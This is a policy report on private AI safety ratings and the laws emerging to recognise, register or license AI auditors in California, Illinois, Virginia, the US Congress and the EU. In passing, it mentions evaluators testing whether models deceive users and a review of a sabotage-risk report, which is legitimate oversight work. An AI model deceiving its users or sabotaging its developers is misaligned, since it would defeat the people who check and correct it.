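# Private AI safety ratings: legal status, governance, and how governments rely on them or contest them

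## What AI safety ratings are and who publishes them

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or rank for how responsibly a company develops its AI systems or how safe one of its products is. The best-known ratings come from private organisations: charities, university groups and research nonprofits. The practice is recent. A Stanford-led group began scoring developers on their openness in 2023, and in October 2024 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded six companies on how they identify and limit dangers in their models. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Time that the ratings were meant "to fill a hole" until governments did such assessments themselves.

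A rating body is any private organisation that publishes a judgement of this sort, and a rated company is the developer it judges, whether or not that company took part. Four kinds of product are described as independent scrutiny, and they differ in what the assessors were able to see and how much they are prepared to vouch for. A headline about "experts" may refer to a panel of professors reading company websites, a tester with early access to an unreleased model, or an auditor going through internal records.

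### Indices built from public evidence

An index is a published comparison of several companies scored on the same indicators. Its raters mostly work from outside the companies, using published policies, research papers and system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), along with any answers the companies give to a questionnaire. They can justify the comparison from this material but can seldom check whether the material is accurate.

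The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI, best shows how this works. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, was published on 7 July 2026. It covers nine companies from the United States, China and Europe on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. FLI staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside specialists in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies domain by domain, and FLI averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, Meta with a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with a D- each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral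 failed. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers preparations for systems that match or exceed human abilities. FLI concedes that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

SaferAI's ratings are much narrower, covering only safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will identify and contain catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%; the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding, but a company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every one would have scored 51%. The ratings cover written commitments, not whether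 companies keep them, so a company that keeps modest promises could score below one that breaks ambitious ones.

FLI took its indicators for the safety-frameworks domain, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, but its own panel did the grading. The panel gave Anthropic a B-, while SaferAI gave the company 34% for the same kind of document. Both ranked Anthropic first. Some of the gap between the scores may come from the half-year between the two exercises, but much of it probably comes from where each organisation set the top of its scale.

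A third index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures disclosure. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton use it to score the makers of large general-purpose models on what they reveal about data, computing power, usage and policies. A developer could in principle do well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last among thirteen companies at 14. The mean was 41, or 40 in the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that drop may come from changes to the index, because the researchers rewrote their indicators and made several harder to meet. A clearer sign of growing secrecy is that 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report,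 down from 74%.

Indices also go out of date. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that FLI credits as an influence and draws on for its record of safety research, was last updated in September 2025, according to FLI. Its scores predate every model that FLI's panel considered in June 2026.

### Evaluations, audits and certificates

Evaluators test the AI system itself, typically by giving a model tasks and recording what it can do, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, or what it tends to do, such as deceiving its users. METR and Apollo Research, both nonprofits, are among the few specialised organisations that do this for the most advanced models. Their results record what a specific model did under specific conditions, which is more direct evidence than anything in a policy document. The results can soon go out of date, however, because companies often change their systems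 and seldom invite the testers back after each change.

How much an evaluator can find out depends on what the developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that around the turn of the year most evaluators had the same access as any paying customer, which meant they could send a model inputs and read its outputs. METR, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes had received more in a few pilots. The most Brundage and colleagues knew of any evaluator receiving was the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, some internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Pre-launch access rarely began more than a few weeks before release.

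Evaluators of this type usually publish findings but not grades. Even METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the companies' safety policies, does not score them.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, turns its tests into ratings. It moved this work into a new Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026, and Common Sense Media (2026) describes car crash-test ratings as the model. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers pose as various kinds of teenagers, where possible on accounts registered to minors with the protections switched on. They repeat many prompts because chatbots' answers vary. Each product receives one of five risk levels, from "minimal" to "unacceptable". The overall level is deliberately not an average, so a severe harm that occurs often enough sets the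 rating however well the product does elsewhere.

In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". OpenAI responded that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls had finished activating, according to the Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), which also notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI. Such disputes are typical of outside testing, because the company knows in detail how its product works, the tester has to infer it, and readers cannot easily tell who is right.

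An audit should narrow that gap. It checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information such as internal records, interviews with staff and sometimes access to the model's inner workings. Like an accountant who reads a firm's books and signs an opinion for people who may not see them, an auditor can vouch, with a stated degree of confidence, that a particular claim is true. The publisher of an index cannot. For the leading AI developers, such audits are still mostly a plan. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing in their full sense does not yet exist, although they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. Their author list suggests that the field is small, as it includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, people from the company behind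 the certificate described next, and Robert Trager, who sat on FLI's 2026 panel.

A certifier states whether a product met a standard on a certain date. AIUC-1 is the most visible certificate for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own by operating other software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025. *What is AIUC-1?*, from ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, counts 51 requirements under six headings. The vendor undergoes an audit every year and technical retests every quarter. Schellman, a compliance firm, was the first accredited auditor, and *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the same service from BSI, the British standards body. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recognises certified companies in its public registry.

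In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares the certification with credit rating before 2008, when the companies issuing debt paid the agencies that rated it. The vendor decides which of its agents to submit and picks its own auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses on any agent they had certified too generously. This gives them a reason to be strict if the insured losses are large enough to outweigh the fees. The certificate covers a product that a business wants to buy, so it does not assess whether the developer of the underlying model is prepared for a catastrophe.

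The main bodies, with the latest date known for the work of each:

| Body | What it assesses | Latest | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Nine developers' safety practices | July 2026 | Letter grades |
| SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | July 2026 | Percentages |
| Stanford CRFM | Thirteen developers' disclosures | December 2025 | Score out of 100 |
| AI Lab Watch | Developers' work against catastrophic risk | September 2025 | Comparative scores |
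| Common Sense Media | AI products that children use | October 2026 | Five risk levels |
| METR, Apollo Research | Advanced models | January 2026 | Written findings |
| AIUC | AI agents that companies sell | 2026 | Certificate, valid for 12 months |

### Who uses the ratings

Journalists are the most visible users of these ratings. Fortune (2025) reported FLI's previous edition as a set of bad grades for the industry, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* did much the same for the Summer 2026 edition. Axios also reported that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its worries. It included Mistral's objection that the method penalises developers who release their models openly.

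Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the rated companies, and cited the participation of more than half of them, though he has an interest in believing this. Five of the eight companies in the previous edition had also responded, and xAI, which used to respond, did not do so this time.

The evidence about investors is mostly about how they could use ratings. Stelling and colleagues plausibly suggest that investors could use framework scores to judge their exposure to AI risk, but give no example of one who did. For buyers, the trade magazine eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends treating FLI's grades as a benchmark of how a vendor governs itself, and warns that they do not certify how any model behaves in use. AIUC-1 is designed to help vendors sell their products, and *AIUC-1 Certification*, a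 guide from the vendor Fin, mentions a badge for the website footer. Insurers can also use AIUC-1 directly. ElevenLabs says that certification let "leading insurers" write AI-specific cover for the first time, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

Few official uses of these ratings are known. The Future of Life Institute's page for its index lists the newspapers and broadcasters that covered each past edition, but no court or agency. Common Sense Media has had more contact with lawmakers than the other publishers. According to its site, it has testified to Congress about the harms of chatbots to children. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* that the new institute, which has a budget of $20 million a year, already works with federal and state policymakers. In *New risk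 assessment of AI features included in Google Search*, the California School Boards Association (CSBA) told the state's school boards about Common Sense Media's July 2026 rating of those features, which was again "unacceptable".

In these cases a rating body took its findings to officials, or an association passed them along, which is different from a regulator or judge basing a decision on a grade. It is easier to document raters using the law. FLI gave its reviewers a summary of California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as background for their grading. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for departing from it. The fine does not depend on whether SaferAI scored that framework at 34% or 8%.

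A safety grade can be rough if it only appears in newspapers. Once a contract, an insurance policy or a public decision depends on it, somebody will have a reason to attack it. It then matters what legal status the rating body has and whether it needs any, what makes the grade hard to overturn when the rated company or a court examines it line by line, and what a government may do with the grade or to the people who published it.

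## Rating with and without official recognition in the United States

Nobody in the United States needs a licence to publish a grade for an AI company. FLI needed no agency's permission to publish its four indices, and neither did SaferAI or Stanford for theirs. But in 2026, states began to write rules for people who check AI companies. California will let assessors apply for official recognition of their competence and will bar unregistered people from one kind of audit. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. These rules don't apply to a rating body that only publishes ratings. If it takes on work that the laws cover, a state may regulate how it does that work, and sometimes whether it may do it at all.

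### Publishing without permission

The leading case for staying a publisher concerns investment newsletters. Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advice business until courts convicted him of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, revoked his registration. Lowe kept selling newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him because federal law generally bars unregistered people from working as investment advisers.

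In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without dissent, but the justices gave different reasons. The majority held that he fell within the statute's exception for genuine publications of general and regular circulation, because he gave every subscriber the same advice, nobody had shown that he was paid to promote particular shares, and he did not time his issues to move the market. His criminal record did not matter, since he was not managing anyone's money. Three justices thought the exception did not cover him but the First Amendment did. In their view, the government may license professionals who manage a client's affairs and exercise judgement on the client's behalf. Without that relationship, a licensing rule restricts speaking and publishing.

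The majority decided only what one federal statute meant, and only three justices accepted the constitutional argument. That argument has held up well, though. In 2018, the Court refused in *NIFLA v. Becerra* to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, while leaving states room to regulate professional conduct.

FLI's index is clearly on the same side of the line as Lowe's newsletters. All readers see the same grades, none of them is FLI's client, and the panel does not advise any particular investor or school. Charging for copies would not change this, since Lowe charged too. A rating body would be in a weaker position if it privately assessed one developer for an insurer deciding whether to cover that developer, or advised a company on how to raise its grade. Both are judgements made for a client, and states have long licensed that sort of work.

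An unlicensed publisher of safety ratings cannot legally require companies to cooperate. Companies can decline to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute can only report that they did. Its grades also have no legal effect by themselves. Official recognition is meant to help with both problems, but the laws passed so far do so only in part.

### The idea of licensed verifiers

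Most of the American proposals draw partly on regulatory markets, an idea that Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private firms to make sure developers achieved them. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm but could choose which one. The firms would then compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking, and the government could concentrate on supervising the firms. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient firm, so the scheme depends on the government noticing leniency and withdrawing licences for it.

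Fathom, an advocacy group, has promoted a version of this to state legislatures, calling the licensed firms independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, governments would set the safety and security outcomes, and competing expert bodies would verify that products meet them. Legislators have so far taken up parts of the plan.

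| Measure | Stage in December 2026 | Status for assessors | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Optional designation as an IVO | Procedures due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Compulsory registration for certain audits | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | None, but developers must hire an auditor | 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted as a study | None yet | Report due by 1 November 2026 |
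| Great American AI Act | Draft, not enacted | Federal licence | None |

### California: designation as an IVO

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves most of the detail to the state's Government Operations Agency, which has to decide how an assessor applies for designation, what it must show and how it can lose the status. Companies, universities and nonprofits can apply. Since the agency has until 2028 to set up the procedure, California may not have a designated IVO before then.

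An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. Among other things, the agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical skill, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Critics of letting companies pay their assessors doubt that these limits are enough to keep an assessor honest.

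The grounds for suspension or termination are broad, including conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, misstatements in audit reports, and any conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The last ground could matter to a rating body that gives harsh grades. If the body were an IVO, a company unhappy with its rating could complain to an agency as well as to the press.

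A designated IVO reports to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods, its governance and any relevant changes in its funding. It does not have to report which systems it assessed or how those systems performed.

Designation has little legal force. SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, and the agency must state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable. The only provision with an effect in court applies to suits over harm caused by an AI system, where the fact that the system was audited in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

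Read literally, that sentence rewards the use of a recognised standard, so an audit by an undesignated auditor could also count. It is also unclear which standards qualify, and lawyers will probably argue over this in the first case where it matters. The agency must identify and consider existing standards when it drafts its criteria, but the law does not clearly require it to publish a list of approved ones.

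The bill was much more ambitious in June. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have tested whether a system complied with state law, and the advanced standards whether it went substantially beyond that. IVOs, which the committee's staff described as "effectively super-auditors", would have specialised in the advanced standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and that it was unclear whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, rules.

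The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the slimmer one by 37 to 0. The final law has neither the commission nor any state-written standards. A designation will therefore mean that California considers an assessor competent to measure risk, but the state will not have decided how much risk is too much. That decision was the government's main job in the regulatory-markets plan.

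### California: registration for covered audits

Under AB 1405, which became law on the same day, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The bill's text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system and that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

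An auditor registers by filing information, without first having its competence tested. It gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it works, any accreditations, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency issues a registration number, which the auditor must include in its advertising, and publishes the information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

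The heavier duties concern the audit itself. The auditor must give the client a signed report with the results, the evidence for them, the deficiencies it found and the measures that would fix them. The report must also describe what the auditor could not assess and where its access or evidence was insufficient. Most evaluators of AI models now disclose less about the conditions under which they worked. Auditors must keep their documentation for ten years.

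A registered auditor may not take on a client if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee does not count. It may not audit its own work, so a group that helped a developer write its safety controls could not later be hired to check them. It also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

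Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. If the agency finds a violation, it may refer the matter to the Attorney General. It may also remove the auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law sets no specific penalty for someone who never registers, although California's Unfair Competition Law often lets public prosecutors sue businesses that break other statutes.

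Licensed accountants have an easier route. They must still register, but they can meet the law's requirements on independence and most of the content of reports by following their profession's own standards. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The large accounting firms already have these standards and the staff to apply them, while a small nonprofit that understands AI models better would have to build the same procedures from scratch.

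### Is an index a covered AI audit?

Being free does not exempt an index from AB 1405, because the ban covers conducting an audit as well as selling one. FLI's index also overlaps in subject matter with California law, since it grades the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow.

The definition requires more than a shared subject, however. A covered audit must assess the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and FLI's reviewers, who work from outside, cannot examine those controls. FLI's grades also do not measure legal compliance. A company could satisfy SB 53 and still get a D in existential safety, which SB 53 does not require it to plan for in anything like FLI's terms.

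The rest of the law is written for auditors who have clients. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses an AI system or model "on behalf of a third party", and the auditor's main duty is to deliver a report to the company it audited. FLI, by contrast, chose its nine companies itself, and several did not take part.

The ban applies to any "person" rather than any "AI auditor", so a lawyer could read it literally and argue that it covers people without clients. On that reading, California would require people to register even though the register was not designed to admit them. The law would also become a licensing requirement for publishing, and the *Lowe* concurrence gives a court good reason to avoid that result.

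FLI's index is therefore almost certainly not a covered AI audit. No court has interpreted the definition, and the agency may still clarify it by regulation before 2029.

Other publishers come closer to having to register. Common Sense Media tests products itself but has no client, so its ratings probably don't require registration either. Auditors for the AIUC-1 certificate do have clients, and state law may require some of the controls they examine, so they should expect to register. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk is harder to classify. If METR did a similar review in 2029 and also checked whether Anthropic was following the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow, the work would look a lot like a covered audit, whether or not METR charged for it.

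These cases would have been easy under the 2025 draft, which defined a covered audit as one required by state statute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems, so that definition would have covered almost no audits. The final wording also covers audits that companies commission voluntarily, which for now make up nearly all AI audits.

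### Illinois: a yearly audit without a licensed auditor

California has repeatedly tried to make audits compulsory. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the requirement was later dropped. Business groups gave one reason for their opposition in a letter about AB 1405, writing that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no common procedures or rules of professional conduct.

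Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It covers developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

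Illinois does not license or register these auditors. The developer picks one, subject to conditions in the statute. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have shown that it is competent, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that brings in a few specialists could qualify, and so could a research nonprofit that learns to audit. If a developer chooses badly, the state can act only afterwards. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

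In return, the auditor gets a legal right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Index publishers have no such right. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict their note-taking and copying.

The auditor then reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports, describes material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Audits and ratings each cover things the other misses. The auditor does not grade the framework, so a developer whose framework promised little could pass easily, whereas SaferAI would mark it down.

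Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and must describe what it removed and why, as far as those interests allow.

The officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. Legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes hold an unredacted report, since they exempted such reports from public-records requests. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit,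 but would first need a reason to sue, which may be in the passages the company removed.

Illinois may help publishers such as FLI more than California does, even though the Illinois act gives them no status. From 2028 they should be able to cite a yearly report on each of the largest companies by someone who has been inside it. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes FLI's assumption that company reports are truthful a little safer.

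It is unsettled how the Illinois audits will fit with California's register. Companies may use the same internal controls to comply with both states' laws, so an Illinois audit could also meet the definition in AB 1405. AB 1405 does not affect audits required under "any other statute" that takes effect before it does, and the Illinois requirement starts a year earlier. It is unclear whether California's legislators meant to include other states' statutes.

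### Virginia: from licence to study

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, was closer to regulatory markets than anything that has passed. It would have required every IVO to hold a state licence. Applicants would have had to name the risks they meant to verify, propose an acceptable level for each, and explain how they would measure whether a product met it. The licence would have covered only the risks for which the state's technology agency found the plan adequate.

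The agency would have had to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete, if a change compromised its independence from the AI industry, or if a product it had verified caused material harm of the type it had undertaken to prevent. Even a careful IVO could have lost its licence over one accident, although the agency could have allowed it to fix the problem first. The rule would have made verifiers cautious, and it might also have left the state with too few applicants.

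None of this became law. The enacted version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), orders the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the feasibility and cost of an IVO framework. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme. The change made the bill easy to support. Fathom (2026) reports votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, and calls Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation.

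Delegate Cliff Hayes, who introduced the House version and chairs the commission, told Radio IQ in October that the state will regulate AI in its 2027 session. According to Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026), Hayes had earlier blamed the lack of regulation on President Trump's threat to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. Hayes expected the 2027 agenda to include chatbots, children's safety and online privacy, but his list did not include verifiers. The legislature's researchers also warned that the office that drafts its bills has limited expertise in technology law, and a licensing scheme on the January model would be hard to draft.

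### The federal drafts

In June 2026 Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which combines the Illinois duty with the Virginia licence. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. The draft calls for an audit every six months, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

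Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these IVOs would judge whether a developer's framework provides acceptable protection against catastrophe, as well as checking compliance. SaferAI and FLI already make similar judgements, but IVOs would see the company's internal records and give their opinions to the government. They could refer violations to the US Attorney General, and to state attorneys general who had asked for such referrals. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The Center could revoke an IVO's licence for material failures of independence, obsolete methods or non-compliance. How much of this judgement a government may hand to private firms is a separate constitutional question.

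For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, which would clearly include the Illinois audit requirement. At least parts of California's two laws are more likely to survive, because the laws regulate assessors and also cover AI systems in use, and the draft would not override state laws on use and deployment.

Congress had not enacted the draft by early December 2026, so there is no federal licence for AI assessors. In October, Politico published a confidential rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would not require evaluators to hold a licence, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. It would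 also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In its June policy framework, Anthropic had suggested "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators", along with government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. The framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, also proposed that evaluators publish their own reviews of a company's risk reports and say where they disagreed.

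A licence lets the government remove incompetent or captured evaluators before they do damage, but it takes time to set up and gives whoever runs the licensing office power over who may criticise the companies from the inside. With so few qualified evaluators, a demanding licence could also leave a handful of firms to audit the whole industry. If evaluators need no licence, much depends on who chooses them, because a developer that can hire anyone who meets a general description will be tempted to hire someone agreeable.

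### Should a certificate protect the company in court?

Where the law does not require audits, developers need another reason to get them. Fathom lists three possible incentives: an advantage over competitors, legal certainty, and protection from tort claims, in which injured people sue for compensation. Tort protection caused the trouble in California.

Under an early version of SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for renewable three-year terms (version history in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had exercised reasonable care, though the injured person could have rebutted this with evidence.

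On paper, the presumption would mostly have restated the existing burden of proof, since a person who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless. On its face, it would not have affected claims that do not depend on carelessness, such as some claims over defective products. Its practical value would have come early in a case, when the evidence of carelessness would mostly have been in the developer's own files. The developer could have produced its certificate, asked the judge to dismiss the suit for lack of contrary evidence, and pressed the other side to settle cheaply.

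Supporters of such protection see it as a fair exchange. The developer accepts outside checks that the law does not otherwise require and gets some predictability, and the public gets safer products. But the exchange is fair only if the certificate is good evidence of care. It might not be in a market where verifiers compete for developers' business and nobody has yet shown that an AI audit predicts accidents. Injured people would then bear their own losses because of a lenient certificate they had no part in choosing.

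By June 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption, and the final law has only the sentence that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive. A court would probably have treated a serious audit as relevant anyway, but the sentence makes it harder for a plaintiff to keep the audit from the jury or for a developer to argue that the audit is conclusive.

The California laws may give a cautious company a reason to avoid voluntary audits. Under AB 1405, the auditor must record each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to fix it. If the company does nothing and someone is hurt, the plaintiff's lawyers will ask for that report. A developer that never commissioned an audit has no such report to hand over. The presumption in the earlier version of SB 813 would have partly offset that risk.

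The federal draft would instead protect the verifier, making IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by an AI model they had audited. Without something like this, a single catastrophe could bankrupt a small audit firm, and insurers might refuse to cover the firm. But the fear of being sued also helps keep auditors careful, and under the draft the main threat left to a negligent IVO would be the loss of its licence. Virginia's original bill put the risk on the verifier and gave no liability protection to anyone.

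For now, the reasons to hire a California IVO are mostly commercial. An insurer might lower a company's premium for doing so, or a large customer might require it in a contract. The agency has until 2028 to produce a designation that insurers or customers would want to rely on.

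## Official roles for private assessors in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, creates four official roles for outside assessors. None of them involves grading companies for the public, and FLI and SaferAI can publish in Europe without holding one. But the roles come with access that index publishers never get, and some have consequences for the company being assessed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the details in July 2026, so guides written before then often give the wrong dates.

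The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities enforce most of the other rules.

| Role | Who appoints the assessor | What the assessor may see | What the finding does | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | A national authority designates it and the provider hires it | Technical file, data and, if necessary, the model | Decides whether the provider gets a certificate it needs | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
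| External evaluator under the Code of Practice | The developer | Model versions with fewer safeguards, written reasoning | Goes into the developer's report to the AI Office | Since August 2025 |
| Independent expert | The Commission | As much as the developer's own staff, or more | Gives the Commission evidence for a decision | Since August 2026 |
| Scientific panel member | The Commission | Public evidence and information that the Commission requests | May start an investigation | Since June 2026 |

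### Notified bodies

A notified body is a testing or certification organisation, usually a private firm, that a member state has vetted and reported to the Commission. Notified bodies already certify medical devices and lifts. Under the AI Act they will also assess some high-risk systems, meaning systems the Act treats as a serious danger to health, safety or fundamental rights.

For most of the sensitive uses listed in the EU AI Act, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system without a notified body. Biometric identification and similar systems can require a notified body, but usually not if the provider fully applies official standards. AI inside a regulated product needs an outside check only if the law on that product requires one. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models, the subject of most safety ratings.

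An organisation that wants the role applies to its national authority and must show that it is competent, insured and independent of the companies it will assess. It may not advise them. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. Since July, the notification has had to specify the types of AI system the body may assess, using a fixed list of codes. Bodies that already certify products under older EU laws may assess the AI in those products for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

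The provider chooses the notified body and pays its fee, so this is a company-pays model. The body has access to the technical documentation and the training and testing data. If that is not enough, it can make a reasoned request for access to the model itself, including its parameters. The provider cannot lawfully put the system on the EU market without the certificate, which the body can later suspend or withdraw. No other private assessor has this much power under the Act.

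The power is not yet in use for AI. The Omnibus postponed the rules for the listed sensitive uses, which include biometrics, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment needed for a system that the AI Office supervises.

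FLI would have little reason to apply, because the work does not cover the companies' plans for advanced AI. As an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, it could also find it hard to show the impartiality that the Act requires.

### Evaluators whom the developer chooses

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Act lets them do the testing themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, calls for outside testing. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the large Western developers did, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

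Under that chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. Evaluators qualify if they know the risk, have experience testing models and can keep sensitive information secure. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

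The company decides whether to release a model, and an evaluator with alarming results cannot stop the release. However, the company must include any available evaluators' reports in the safety report it sends to the AI Office. It must also justify its choice of evaluators or explain why it had none. This makes it harder for a company to hire a weak evaluator unnoticed, if the AI Office reads the explanation.

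The Code gives outside evaluators more access after a model's release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' written reasoning. They must publish their criteria for selecting applicants. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. A rating body that tests models could use this route without becoming the company's contractor, although the company still decides who qualifies.

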